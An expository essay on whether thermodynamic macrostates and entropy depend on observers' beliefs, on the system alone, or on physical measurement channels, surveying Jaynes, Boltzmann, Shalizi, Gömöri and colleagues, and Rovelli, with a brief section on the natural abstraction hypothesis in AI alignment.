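# Whether macrostates and abstractions depend on physical measurement channels or on minds

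## What is a macrostate, and what could it depend on?

In statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its particles, a macrostate is a summary of a physical system that leaves out almost all of its detail. The standard example is a gas in a closed box. A complete description of the gas, called a microstate, gives the position and velocity of every molecule. This takes 6N numbers for N molecules, three for each position and three for each velocity. An engineer who wants to know whether the box will burst asks instead for the pressure, temperature and volume, and an enormous number of microstates share any given values of these. A macrostate is thus a set of microstates that a given description treats as one.

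A macrostate takes far less information to specify than the microstate it summarises. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore give figures for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. Specifying its microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ yes-or-no answers, compared with an average of 33.3 for its internal energy, the only large-scale quantity still free to fluctuate.

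### Some vocabulary

A way of describing the gas sorts all its possible microstates into non-overlapping sets. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition and its sets cells. One partition is finer than another if it draws all the same distinctions and more. For example, rounding temperature down to a tenth of a degree gives a finer partition than rounding it down to a whole degree. Replacing a partition with a coarser one is called coarse-graining. Two partitions can also be incomparable, as when neither the number of molecules in the left half of the box nor the total energy determines the other. Different measurements can give the same partition. For an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume pick out the same macrostates as temperature and entropy.

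In information theory, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no answers (bits) needed to specify a variable under a given probability distribution. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a fair eight-sided die three, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Learning whether the eight-sided die came up odd leaves four equally likely faces, or two bits, so parity and face share one bit. The argon's microstate determines its internal energy, so the two share all 33.3 bits of the energy's entropy, out of the microstate's 6.6 × 10²⁰.

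A process is Markovian if its future depends on its past only through its present state. For a particle drifting at constant velocity, position and velocity together are Markovian, but position alone is not, because predicting the next position requires the last two. A summary of a gas can fail to be Markovian in the same way, by leaving out something that its next value depends on.

### Several good descriptions of one fluid

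Shalizi and Moore start from the fact that physicists use different sets of macrostates for the same system. Thermodynamics describes a tank of water by totals and averages for the whole tank. Fluid dynamics describes the same water by the density, energy and momentum at each place. This partition is far finer, so a great many fluid-dynamical macrostates correspond to one thermodynamic macrostate. For a gas, a still finer description counts the molecules in each small range of position and velocity. Physicists believe they can generally get the coarser descriptions from the finer ones by adding up or averaging. Experiments have confirmed both thermodynamics and fluid dynamics very well for many systems.

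Shalizi and Moore argue that if macrostates were simply properties of the water itself, there would be one correct level of description, and physicists would have to use it. But the choice of partition can hardly be arbitrary either. By definition, a partition could sort microstates by whether the trillionth decimal of the total energy is odd, but no one has found that partition useful for building an engine.

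### Beliefs, the system alone, or interactions

One answer is that macrostates are belief-relative, meaning that they depend on someone's beliefs. On this view, a probability distribution over microstates describes what a person knows or expects, a macrostate groups the microstates that the person cannot or does not care to tell apart, and entropy measures how much information about the microstate the person lacks. The physicist E. T. Jaynes is the view's best-known advocate. The view easily resolves the puzzle, because someone with one thermometer in the tank and someone with a hundred know different things about the water, and each uses the macrostates that fit what they know.

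The opposite answer is that macrostates depend on nothing outside the system. It descends from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula S = k log W calculates the entropy of a gas from the size of its macrostate. W is the macrostate's volume in the space of all microstates, and k is a constant that sets the units. (This entropy measures how much the macrostate leaves open about the microstate, whereas the argon's 33.3 bits measure how much information it takes to specify the macrostate.) A gas is in exactly one macrostate at a time, so its Boltzmann entropy can count as a property of the gas itself, as *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) points out.

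Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues defend this tradition in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019). They pick several large-scale variables, each with limited resolution, and put two microstates in the same cell if all the variables agree. At a given energy, the cells differ greatly in volume. Usually a single cell, thermal equilibrium, fills more than 99.99 percent of the total, and the share left to the others shrinks exponentially as the number of molecules grows. Suppose the gas starts in one of the small cells. The laws of mechanics move that cell's microstates around without changing the volume they occupy, and all the even smaller cells combined can hold only a small fraction of them. So for most of these microstates, entropy will not be lower later. Unless the motion is specially matched to the partition, we should expect entropy to rise, which is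 the second law of thermodynamics.

That argument involves no observer, a point Goldstein and colleagues emphasize. Heat does not flow from cold bodies to hot ones in distant stars, where nobody is watching, and it did not do so before there were humans. They therefore see no reason for an explanation of heat flow to include anyone's knowledge.

This is a strong argument against dependence on beliefs, but it assumes a partition of microstates that the system itself does not supply. *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (2022) illustrates the problem with two nearly identical microstates on either side of a boundary between cells. If the boundary is shifted slightly, a gas in one of them changes its macrostate even though no molecule has moved. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that physicists may choose different variables and resolutions, and they call this an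 "anthropomorphic" element in Boltzmann's entropy. They also say that it matters less as the number of molecules grows.

That seems right for small shifts of a boundary, since a slightly larger cell has almost the same logarithm, but not for the choice of variables. When someone removes the wall that held a gas of N molecules in the left half of its box, the gas is, for a moment, still all in the left half. A thermodynamic partition, which uses only total energy, volume and number of molecules, groups this microstate with every other microstate of that energy, and so assigns it the maximum entropy. A fluid-dynamical partition groups it only with microstates in which the right half is empty. Each molecule then has half the room, so the cell is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power N and the entropy is lower by one bit per molecule.

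Goldstein and colleagues have another reply, to the philosopher David Wallace, who had complained that the choice of variables makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective too. They say the entropy is an objective answer to a question that happens to interest humans. This is a good reply, but in making it they give up the claim that macrostates depend on the system alone. Macrostates now also depend on a question, and we still need to explain where the question comes from.

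The remaining answer is that the partition into macrostates comes from physical interactions. A measurement channel is an interaction that makes one system's state depend on some function of another system's microstate, usually a many-to-one function. For example, whether a boiler's safety valve is open or shut depends on the steam pressure, and many arrangements of molecules produce the same pressure. Each such function partitions the microstates into cells, grouping those that give the same value. The valve's partition has two cells, one for open and one for shut, and it would have the same two if nobody knew the boiler existed. Macrostates of this kind are channel-relative, meaning that they depend on which channel connects two systems and not on what anyone believes.

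In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, Rovelli (2015) argues for this answer. In his account, a system's macroscopic variables are the ones through which it is coupled to things outside it, and a cup of tea does not cool because of what he knows or doesn't know about its molecules. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker proposed a similar view in a 2012 book, and Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in *How macrostates come about?*, show in two equivalent ways how the interaction between a system and an observer partitions the system's microstates. Shalizi and Moore also begin with such a function, but in their account it supplies only a starting partition, which the system's dynamics then correct. They call the cells of the corrected partition causal states. This answer also resolves the puzzle of the tank, because one thermometer and a grid of probes are different channels into the same water, and each has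 its own macrostates.

A macrostate could depend on both a measurement channel and a mind. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (Nagasawa, Wakakuwa and colleagues, 2025) defines the macroscopic states of a quantum system relative to a measurement and a prior, which is a probability distribution assumed before the measurement. The measurement could be a channel in the sense above. The prior looks more like something an observer supplies, so anyone who argues that macrostates don't depend on minds will have to account for it.

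### Relative is not the same as subjective

A quantity can depend on the observer without being a matter of opinion, but much of the dispute about entropy confuses the two. Velocity is an example. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and at 105 relative to the track. The passenger has a velocity only relative to something else, but neither figure depends on anyone's opinion, and a radar device on an empty platform would register 105. Rovelli uses the daily rotation of the sky in the same way. The stars go round relative to the Earth because the Earth turns, and they would do so relative to a turning planet with nobody on it. In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) examine the arguments that thermodynamics is tied to the human point of view and conclude from them that it is instead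 relative to resources.

Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in *On the emergence of macrostates*, accordingly describe macrostates as "objective but observer-relative". The comparison with velocity is limited, though, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert 5 into 105 and back, while most partitions can't be converted in both directions. A finer description determines a coarser one, but not the reverse, and when neither partition is finer than the other, neither description determines the other. For example, the average temperature of a tank of water doesn't determine where the water is warmest.

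### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The same question has come up in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a project outline from 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it. For an ideal gas, the summary is its energy, volume and number of molecules. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts humans use every day, and that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same ones. The hypothesis matters for alignment because human values concern large-scale things. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that he cares about his pants and windows and trees, and not so much about quantum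 field fluctuations. If the concept "tree" belongs to the world, a machine that models the world well should learn something like it, and people could hope to find the concept inside the machine and refer to it. But if the concept belongs to human observers, the machine may categorize things differently and misinterpret instructions about trees. In an earlier essay, *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth calls natural abstractions a property of the territory, meaning the world itself, and a commenter replies that ideas are in the mind. In a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth grants that people on an island near the equator may never use the concept of snow, but insists that two people who do have it will not have slightly different versions of it.

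## Why not say that macrostates reflect what someone believes?

The modern form of the belief-relative view comes from E. T. Jaynes. As *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts, he argued in 1957 that statistical mechanics is a kind of statistical inference. A physicist who has measured the energy of a gas still doesn't know its microstate, and so must assign probabilities to the possible microstates. Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the measurements. He reasoned that any other choice would express more confidence than the measurements justify.

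For example, suppose a molecule can have 0, 1 or 2 units of energy, and we know only that the average is half a unit. A fifty-fifty split between 0 and 1 fits this average and has an entropy of 1 bit, but it rules out 2 for no reason. The maximum-entropy rule gives probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. Each extra unit of energy multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.43. Boltzmann and the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs had already found this exponential pattern for matter in thermal equilibrium by physical arguments, while Jaynes derives it from a rule about reasoning.

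The rule also gives the measured entropy. *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) shows that the entropy of the maximum-entropy distribution over microstates matches the entropy that experimenters get from heat and temperature. This holds for liquids and dense gases too, where an older formula of Boltzmann's fails because it uses the distribution of single molecules and leaves out the forces between them.

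In the same paper Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic", using a crystal of Rochelle salt as his example. One experiment might describe the crystal by its temperature, pressure and volume, and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. The entropy is a function of the variables the experimenter uses, so Jaynes thinks it is meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before listing them. Grad (1961) had already written that one object may have many different entropies, depending on the phenomena under study and on the investigator's interests and precision.

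### Does ignorance melt ice?

Shalizi and Moore object that if entropy measures ignorance, an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough about it, which they call absurd. The philosopher David Albert, whom Robertson and Prunkl quote, similarly asks why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee.

On Jaynes's account, molecules melt ice, not anyone's ignorance, and entropy helps someone predict the melting. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) answers the charge of subjectivity by comparing entropy to fishing. The number of fish you can catch is an objective fact, yet it depends on how much you know about how fish behave. That is true of fishing because the fisherman acts on what he knows. But an ice cube melts in an empty kitchen, where nobody is acting on any knowledge of it.

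Goldstein and colleagues also point out that different people can hold incompatible beliefs about the same body, and they doubt that such beliefs could produce a physical law. They say that a defender who counts only rational beliefs has backed away from the idea that entropy is subjective. Jaynes could mostly accept this. His rule assigns the same distribution to everyone who has the same measurements, which leaves little room for personal opinion. But then people's distributions differ because of what they have measured, and that sounds much more like a dependence on measurement channels than on minds.

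Some of Jaynes's followers go further than he did. The blog post *Entropy and Temperature* argues that probability is in the mind, and therefore that entropy and temperature are too. It endorses the claim that a glass of hot water is really cold for anyone who knows the state of every molecule, since that person could extract the heat as electricity and leave ice behind. But that would also require a device that could act on the molecules in time, and without one, the water is as hot for that person as for everyone else.

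### The backwards arrow of time

The ice-cube objection leaves open whether the belief-relative view is at least consistent. In 2004 Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, argued that three of its usual assumptions together make entropy fall with time. They are:

- The laws of motion are invertible, so two different microstates never turn into the same one. (For a classical system they also preserve volume in the space of microstates.)
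- The observer updates probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising them in the light of new evidence.
- The thermodynamic entropy of the system is the entropy of the observer's distribution over its microstates.

Suppose an observer considers all eight microstates of a system equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. The laws of motion then permute the microstates, carrying each to a different one. An observer who works through the permutation still has eight equally likely possibilities, so the entropy is still 3 bits. If the observer then makes a measurement that separates four of the microstates from the other four, four possibilities remain whatever the result, and the entropy falls to 2 bits. Another permutation leaves it at 2, and another measurement can lower it to 1, but no step raises it.

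If X is the microstate and M the reading, then H(X | M) ≤ H(X), which means that a reading doesn't raise the entropy on average. The average stays the same only if the reading carries no information about the microstate. A single surprising reading can still raise the entropy. If the observer gives one microstate a probability of 90 percent and divides the rest equally among eight others, the entropy is 0.77 bits. A reading that excludes the likely microstate leaves eight equal possibilities, or 3 bits. But that happens only one time in ten, and otherwise the entropy drops to zero, so the average afterwards is 0.3 bits. Shalizi says that noiseless measurements always lower the entropy unless they exclude nothing. The example shows that this is too strong, but the result for the average is enough for his argument.

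The argument doesn't require the motion to be chaotic or the system to be in or near equilibrium. Shalizi does allow that readings can stop being informative. Once the observer has measured a conserved quantity such as total energy, measuring it again adds no information, and the entropy stays constant even if the gas started far from equilibrium.

For an ordinary gas, the fall in entropy is tiny. Measuring the energy of Shalizi and Moore's cubic centimetre of argon removes only 33.3 bits on average. The failure of entropy to rise seems to me a more serious problem. If that argon expands into an empty space of equal size, its thermodynamic entropy rises by one bit per molecule, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁹ bits at ordinary pressure. But an observer who follows the expansion with the exact laws of motion records no increase.

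Since real entropy does not fall in closed systems, one of the assumptions must be wrong. Giving up invertibility would mean changing basic physics, and it would not be enough. The motion would also have to create more uncertainty than each measurement removes, whatever we chose to measure. Otherwise, Shalizi writes, observing a system closely enough would keep its entropy from rising.

Jaynes's derivation of the second law in effect gives up Bayes's rule. After each measurement, he applies the maximum-entropy rule to the current reading alone and ignores the earlier ones. Suppose a system has eight microstates, two in macrostate A and six in macrostate B. If it starts in A, its entropy is 1 bit. If both of A's microstates then evolve into microstates in B, an observer who remembers the start still has two possibilities, or 1 bit, but an observer who uses only the current reading has six,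 or about 2.6 bits, and records an increase.

Shalizi finds no statistical justification for dropping the earlier readings. If the observer maximizes entropy subject to all of them, the entropy again fails to rise. Jaynes also insisted on keeping the history in the spin-echo experiment, in which a sample with no net magnetization later becomes strongly magnetized because of what experimenters did to it beforehand. Dropping the past might save computing time, but Shalizi points out that whether this is a good approximation depends on the dynamics, which Jaynes had hoped to leave out. Shalizi would rather give up the third assumption and use Boltzmann's entropy, which measures the size of the current macrostate. Someone who does that can still treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

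### Can the belief-relative view be repaired?

In the main published reply, *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2015), Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues point out that a measurement also tells the observer about the past. In the example with eight microstates, the reading leaves four possible current states, which trace back to four possible starting states. The updated entropy is therefore 2 bits at both times, so it no longer falls. Bartolotta and colleagues also use the cross entropy, which here measures how much an observer who held the original beliefs would learn from being told the exact microstate, if the updated beliefs were correct. It is 3 bits at both times. They prove that the change in cross entropy plus a generalized heat flow out of the system is never negative.

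They tested this on a simulated oscillator in contact with a heat bath. Before a final measurement, the observer's entropy had risen by 0.07 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). After an improbable reading, the change was −1.61 nats, which appeared to violate the second law, but their corrected sum was +0.06 nats.

This is a consistent way to reason about small, fluctuating systems. It doesn't justify identifying thermodynamic entropy with uncertainty, though, because Bartolotta and colleagues find that both quantities stay constant in a closed system. They say that most real systems are open, and that the ordinary entropy increase in those systems is likely to outweigh the effect of measuring. That may be true of a kettle, but for a gas expanding inside an insulated box, the entropy of the observer's distribution has no ordinary increase that could outweigh that effect.

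Another reply is to count the observer's entropy as well as the gas's. By Landauer's principle, resetting one bit of memory produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, so an observer who learns about a gas eventually gives off waste heat when erasing that information. Robertson and Prunkl report that many physicists accept the principle without question, while some philosophers of physics reject it. Even if it is true, it ensures only that the combined entropy of gas and observer doesn't fall. It doesn't account for the increase in the expanding gas's own entropy.

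In the PhysicsOverflow discussion *What are some critiques of Jaynes' approach to statistical mechanics?*, a commenter called genneth replies that Shalizi overlooks Jaynes's requirement of reproducibility. If an experiment is fully reproducible, the observer can already predict its macroscopic results and so learns nothing from reading them. But genneth concludes that the entropy would then be constant, which again is not the second law.

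McGlynn (2025) argues that Jaynes dealt with the constant entropy consistently decades ago. I think that's true of the 1965 paper, but its solution doesn't depend on belief. Jaynes considers an experimenter who can prepare a gas only by setting a few large-scale variables. Each time the gas is prepared, its microstate lands somewhere different in a region of volume W₀. The laws of motion carry that region to a new one of the same volume. For the experiment to end in the same macrostate every time, that macrostate must contain the whole new region, so its volume W′ can't be smaller than W₀. Boltzmann's entropy therefore can't fall in a reproducible process.

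Jaynes says that W₀ measures the observer's ignorance of the microstate and, "perhaps more pertinent", the experimenter's degree of control. The proof depends only on the control. It also gives a physical reason to count all six microstates of B, not just the two that the system could have reached from A, because the final entropy measures every way of realizing that macrostate, however the system got there. This avoids Shalizi's result in the way he recommends, by treating entropy as the size of a macrostate instead of the uncertainty of someone who remembers the whole experiment.

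### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes develops the idea of control in his 1992 paper on the Gibbs paradox. Removing the wall between equal volumes of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure raises the entropy by one bit per molecule as they mix. The increase is the same however similar the gases are, but there is none if they are the same gas. Jaynes argues that Gibbs resolved this puzzle in the 1870s without quantum mechanics, which textbooks usually credit with the solution. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) lists Jaynes among more than a dozen authors who have offered non-quantum solutions, and says that physicists now generally accept that one exists.

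In his example, argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. Chemists ascribe no entropy to mixing them, and this is consistent with all their measurements. In the next century someone discovers Whifnium, an imaginary substance that lets A2 through and stops A1. If A1 and A2 start on opposite sides of a box with a Whifnium piston between them, A2 spreads through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides, while A1 pushes the piston along and does work. Another imaginary substance, Whafnium, does the reverse, so a second piston made of it can collect work from A2. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, the two pistons yield up to about 1,700 joules. This maximum equals the temperature times the entropy of mixing that chemists used to put at zero.

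If the gases mix without pistons, every atom may follow the same path before and after the discovery. But experimenters with Whifnium assign the process an entropy increase, while those without it assign none. Jaynes says neither group is wrong. Each entropy correctly predicts what the experimenters can make happen with the variables they manipulate.

An experimenter with the pistons can also trick one who has never heard of them. The second experimenter sees heat flow in from the surroundings and turn entirely into work while the argon ends up apparently unchanged, which looks like a violation of the second law. The first experimenter knows that the argon's entropy rose by as much as the entropy of the surroundings fell. A third, who knew that A2 was itself a mixture, could trick them both. Jaynes concludes that the second law should be limited to the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower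 entropy by manipulating the variables that define the macrostate.

When the argon gases mix freely, one of his experimenters finds entropy production and the other finds none. *Of dice and men* (2013) compares a change of observer to a change of reference frame, and requires that it leave the rate of entropy production unchanged even if entropy itself varies, so the comparison can't apply here. The experimenters differ over which pistons are available, and so over how much work they can get, whereas two people who differed only in their expectations might be describing the same process in different terms.

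Jaynes did not clearly separate control from information. He writes that the entropy of mixing represents "human information", and that the work we can extract depends on our "subjective" information about the microstate. But on the same pages he describes the macroscopic variables as ones that experimenters measure "and/or control", and says that the greater knowledge in the argon story corresponds exactly to greater control, because it is due to that control.

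In his story, people gain knowledge and control together, but it's possible to have one without the other. Suppose a reliable informant tells a chemist today that A1 is on the left and A2 on the right. The chemist now knows more about the microstate but, without Whifnium, still can't get any work from the mixing. Or suppose someone installs a Whifnium piston by accident, thinking it is steel. A1 will push it along and lift any attached weight, regardless of what anyone believes. The piston's position comes to depend on the pressure of A1 alone, so the piston is a measurement channel for a quantity that a steel piston can't register. Robertson and Prunkl quote the philosopher Wayne Myrvold making a similar point about heat and work. He reads the physicist James Clerk Maxwell as holding that the distinction between them depends on the physical means available to an agent, so he thinks calling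 the distinction subjective is misleading.

Jaynes's claim about control is close to the channel-relative view, and it withstands the objections to his claim about ignorance. He doesn't fully adopt that view because he leaves the choice of variables to people. He says that even after Whifnium is discovered, experimenters may ignore it and keep the old variables, and the old entropy will still work for experiments without the new pistons. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, likewise make the choice of whether to treat particles as distinguishable depend on the experiment's resolution.

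The choice isn't entirely free, however. In the PhysicsOverflow discussion, the mathematician Arnold Neumaier points out that the maximum-entropy rule gives correct results only if the observer supplies the right quantities. If the observer specifies the average of the squared energy instead of the average energy, the rule returns a distribution that disagrees with experiment. Neumaier complains that Jaynes assumes what a theory ought to explain, namely which variables matter. Jaynes requires the chosen variables to have reproducible connections with one another, as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas do, but he relies on experiment to identify them.

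## How can a physical interaction pick out macrostates?

Jaynes left the choice of macroscopic variables to the experimenter. In *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012), Hemmo and Shenker look for the origin of macrostates in the physical relation between an observer and the thing observed. They define a macrostate as a set of microstates that some observer cannot tell apart. They accept that this observer does not know which microstate is the actual one, which could make the definition seem belief-relative, but they trace the ignorance to physics. If the mercury in a thermometer ends up at the same level whichever of two microstates a gas is in, no one can tell the microstates apart by reading the level, whatever they think about the gas.

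Another observer may interact with the gas differently and so have different macrostates. In a passage that Gömöri and colleagues quote, the book calls this relativity "an objective fact about the physical correlations" between an observer and the observed world. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that observers are essential to statistical mechanics. This need not bring minds back into the theory, because they are physicalists who hold that physics can describe everything fundamental in the world, including people. They can therefore treat an observer as another physical system.

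### From joint microstates to macrostates

Gömöri and colleagues formalized this idea. Their observer can be a person or an instrument. The joint microstate of the observer and the system is a pair (o, s), where o is the observer's state and s is the system's state. Mathematically, any o can be paired with any s, but the interaction between the observer and the system, along with other physical conditions, rules out some pairs. The remaining pairs form the accessible region.

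Suppose a thermometer has two states, cold and hot, and a gas has four, s1 to s4. If cold occurs only with s1 or s2, and hot only with s3 or s4, then four of the eight pairs of states are accessible.

The accessible region defines two maps. One takes any set of observer states to the set of all system states that can occur with them, and the other does the reverse. If the first map takes the cells of a partition of the observer's states onto the cells of a partition of the system's states, and the second map takes them back, the system's cells are its macrostates relative to that observer. In the example, the first map takes cold to {s1, s2} and hot to {s3, s4}, and the second takes them back, so these two sets are the gas's macrostates.

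Gömöri and colleagues also give a definition based on how the region is connected. Two accessible pairs are connected if finitely many steps within the region lead from one to the other, where each step changes either the observer's state or the system's state, but not both. A step leads from (cold, s1) to (cold, s2), but no step leads from either pair to one containing hot. The region therefore has two connected pieces, and the gas states in each piece form a macrostate.

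They prove that the two definitions agree. A step that keeps one member of the pair fixed can't cross from one cell to another, so each piece lies within a single cell. Conversely, two pairs that share a member are always connected, so no gas state appears in more than one piece.

If cold can also occur with s3, the first map takes cold to {s1, s2, s3} and hot to {s3, s4}, which overlap. Steps lead from (cold, s1) to (cold, s3), then to (hot, s3) and (hot, s4), so the whole region is connected. Only the trivial macrostate remains, the set of all four gas states. If the four gas states are equally likely and s3 gives each reading half the time, the reading still carries 0.70 bits of information about the gas, compared with 1 bit for the first thermometer.

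The interaction sets a finest partition, but the definition also allows every coarser version of it. If a thermometer with three readings sorts the gas states into three macrostates, then merging two of the readings, along with the two matching sets of gas states, gives another pair of partitions that meets the definition. Merging all three does too. The accessible region rules out partitions that split any of the finest partition's macrostates, but it gives a physicist no reason to choose the finest partition over a coarser one.

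### Slow and noisy instruments

Real thermometers often resemble the spoiled one. A cold thermometer placed in a hot gas still reads cold for a while, so pairs such as (cold, s3) are accessible during that time. Gömöri and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to keep the strict definition but exclude from the accessible region the joint microstates in which the thermometer and gas have not yet reached equilibrium. The other is to weaken the definition, and they describe three ways to do this.

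The mildest relaxation of the strict definition lets some observer states indicate nothing. Suppose the dial has a third state, "still moving", which can occur with any gas state. Under the strict definition, this third state connects all the gas states to one another. If we ignore it, the "cold" and "hot" readings still divide the gas states between them. A more liberal version also allows system states that no observer state indicates. If the gas had a fifth state that only ever occurred while the dial was moving, "cold" and "hot" would still pick out two separate sets of gas states, but neither set would include the fifth.

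The weakest version is statistical. It requires only that some quantity of the observer, such as the height of the mercury, allow a reliable inference to some quantity of the system. Only this version helps with the thermometer that sometimes reads cold in s3. Gömöri and colleagues say it is more epistemic than the others and may suit cases with measurement errors, environmental noise or vague macroscopic concepts.

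These repairs make the account more realistic but less purely physical. The strict definition needs only a list of the pairs that can occur, while the statistical one also needs probabilities and some standard of reliability. We discard readings taken before the mercury settles because of what we use thermometers for. But a machine can impose that last restriction without us. A thermostat with a built-in delay responds only to the settled reading, so its heater depends on the settled partition even when no one is home.

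### Two observers of one system

A thermometer and a pressure gauge partition the states of a gas differently. To compare two observers who measure the same system together, Gömöri and colleagues use joint microstates (x, y, z), where x describes the first observer, y the second and z the system. The table gives three of their examples and omits the trivial macrostate.

| Accessible joint microstates | First observer's macrostates | Second observer's macrostates |
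|---|---|---|
| (x1, y1, z1), (x2, y2, z1), (x3, y3, z2) | {z1}, {z2} | {z1}, {z2} |
| (x1, y1, z1), (x1, y2, z2), (x2, y2, z3) | {z1, z2}, {z3} | {z1}, {z2, z3} |
| (x1, y1, z1), (x1, y1, z2), (x2, y2, z1), (x2, y2, z2) | none | none |

In the top row, the observers share their macrostates. In the middle row, they have different macrostates, and the two partitions are incomparable because the first observer can't separate z1 from z2 and the second can't separate z2 from z3. In another example, every state of the second observer can occur with every state of the system, as when a gauge has come loose from its tank. That observer therefore has no macrostates, regardless of what the first one registers.

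In the bottom row, the two observers agree perfectly, since x1 always occurs with y1 and x2 with y2, but neither is correlated with the system. Two dials wired only to each other would behave this way. Agreement between observers therefore does not prove that they have found a macrostate of anything. It becomes good evidence once we know that one observer is correlated with the system, because the other must then be correlated with it too, and through the same partition.

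Gömöri and colleagues apply this to a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer in one container of gas. The two liquids need not partition the gas's microstates in the same way, but in practice their readings match. They suggest that the common cause of this match is the gas's temperature, which they call an inherent property of the system. Their account of observer-relative macrostates therefore still relies on a property of the gas alone.

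### Why do the things we can register obey laws?

Hemmo and Shenker's account makes macrostates relative, so its use of the word "inherent" needs explaining. They say that thermodynamic macrostates have two independent aspects. The first is that human observers cannot distinguish the microstates within a macrostate. The second is that these same sets of microstates follow regular patterns because of how the particles move. The first aspect depends on the interaction between observer and system, and the second on interactions inside the system.

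According to the ideal gas law, for example, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature for a fixed number of molecules. Gömöri and colleagues treat all three quantities as functions of the gas's microstate, and the law relates the values of these functions whether or not anyone measures them. They then imagine a world in which the law still holds but nothing expands when heated, hot bodies do not glow, and no other process makes one thing's state depend on another's temperature. In that world, a gas's temperature would not be a macrostate, because no observer could register it.

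Conversely, Hemmo and Shenker point out that other sets of microstates may behave regularly without matching anything we can perceive, in which case we have no theories about them. They call the useful overlap between what humans can distinguish and what obeys thermodynamics a contingent fact about how humans are built, and suggest in a footnote that natural selection might explain it.

A second overlap, between two ways of partitioning a thermometer's microstates, is also contingent. Gömöri and colleagues describe reading a thermometer as another interaction, between the instrument and a person's eyes and brain. This interaction partitions the thermometer's microstates by the mercury levels a person can see, while the interaction with the gas partitions them by the temperature they indicate. If the mercury moved only a hair's breadth for every hundred degrees, the thermometer would register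 the temperature, but nobody could read it. Gömöri and colleagues also speculate that mental states arise where the brain can make distinctions. Perception would then be a correlation between coarse states of the brain and coarse states of the world.

An interaction alone can explain why pressure and temperature are measurable, but not why they are worth recording. Many other many-to-one functions of the microstate could be measurable by some instrument yet follow no simple law. Excluding them requires looking at the system's own dynamics, as Shalizi and Moore do.

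### Rovelli's box of air

Rovelli, who cites Hemmo and Shenker's book, gives the same idea in a form that yields an entropy. Choose some macroscopic observables A₁, A₂ and so on, each of them a function of the microstate. The entropy of a system in microstate s is then

S_A(s) = log ∫ ds′ ∏ₙ δ(Aₙ(s′) − Aₙ(s)).

The integral runs over all microstates s′, and the delta functions keep only those for which every chosen observable has the same value as for s. This is Boltzmann's entropy, the logarithm of the cell's volume, except that the symbol also lists the observables. It applies to any single microstate and doesn't require probabilities over microstates. For a system with finitely many microstates, the integral becomes a count. If the first thermometer's reading is the only observable, each of the four gas states has an entropy of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With no observables, each would have an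 entropy of 2 bits.

For Rovelli, the system's couplings to its surroundings determine the list, although a physicist could write down a different one.

His example is a box of air. If the air interacts with its surroundings through one ordinary piston, the piston responds to and changes the total volume, and one entropy function describes the air. If the same box instead has two pistons, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen, each piston confines only the gas that cannot pass through it. The surroundings can then change the volumes of the two gases independently, and a different entropy function with more variables describes the air.

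Suppose air is one part oxygen to four parts nitrogen, and the gases begin in separate parts of the box at equal temperature and pressure. As they mix, the entropy associated with the two pistons rises by about 0.72 bits per molecule. The entropy associated with the single piston does not change, because the total volume and energy stay the same. This is Jaynes's example of the two kinds of argon, but with real gases. Rovelli writes that the cases differ in whether the physical coupling is present, and that "abstract" knowledge of how much oxygen the air contains makes no difference.

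He also gives an example from outside the laboratory. The Earth receives energy from the Sun as high-frequency light and sends the same amount back to space at lower frequencies. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency, so more photons leave than arrive, and the entropy, which is roughly proportional to the number of photons, goes up. That entropy depends on describing the light by its energy and frequency and ignoring details such as the phase of each photon. The description is not arbitrary, because living things respond to energy and frequency over small regions and not to those details, and plants were using the difference between incoming and outgoing light long before anyone had a concept of entropy.

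Rovelli (2021) conjectures in *The layers that build up the notion of time* that even the direction of time may depend on how we are coupled to the rest of the world. The account of macrostates doesn't depend on that conjecture.

### Observational entropy

Rovelli's formula assigns an entropy to a system in one definite microstate. Physicists also want an entropy for a system whose state gives only probabilities for what a measurement would find, as quantum states usually do. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed one in 1932. It differs from what is now called von Neumann entropy, which he had just defined and which he warned could not be the entropy of thermodynamics. Von Neumann entropy stays constant in any closed system, even when a gas expands into empty space, and it is zero for every fully specified quantum state.

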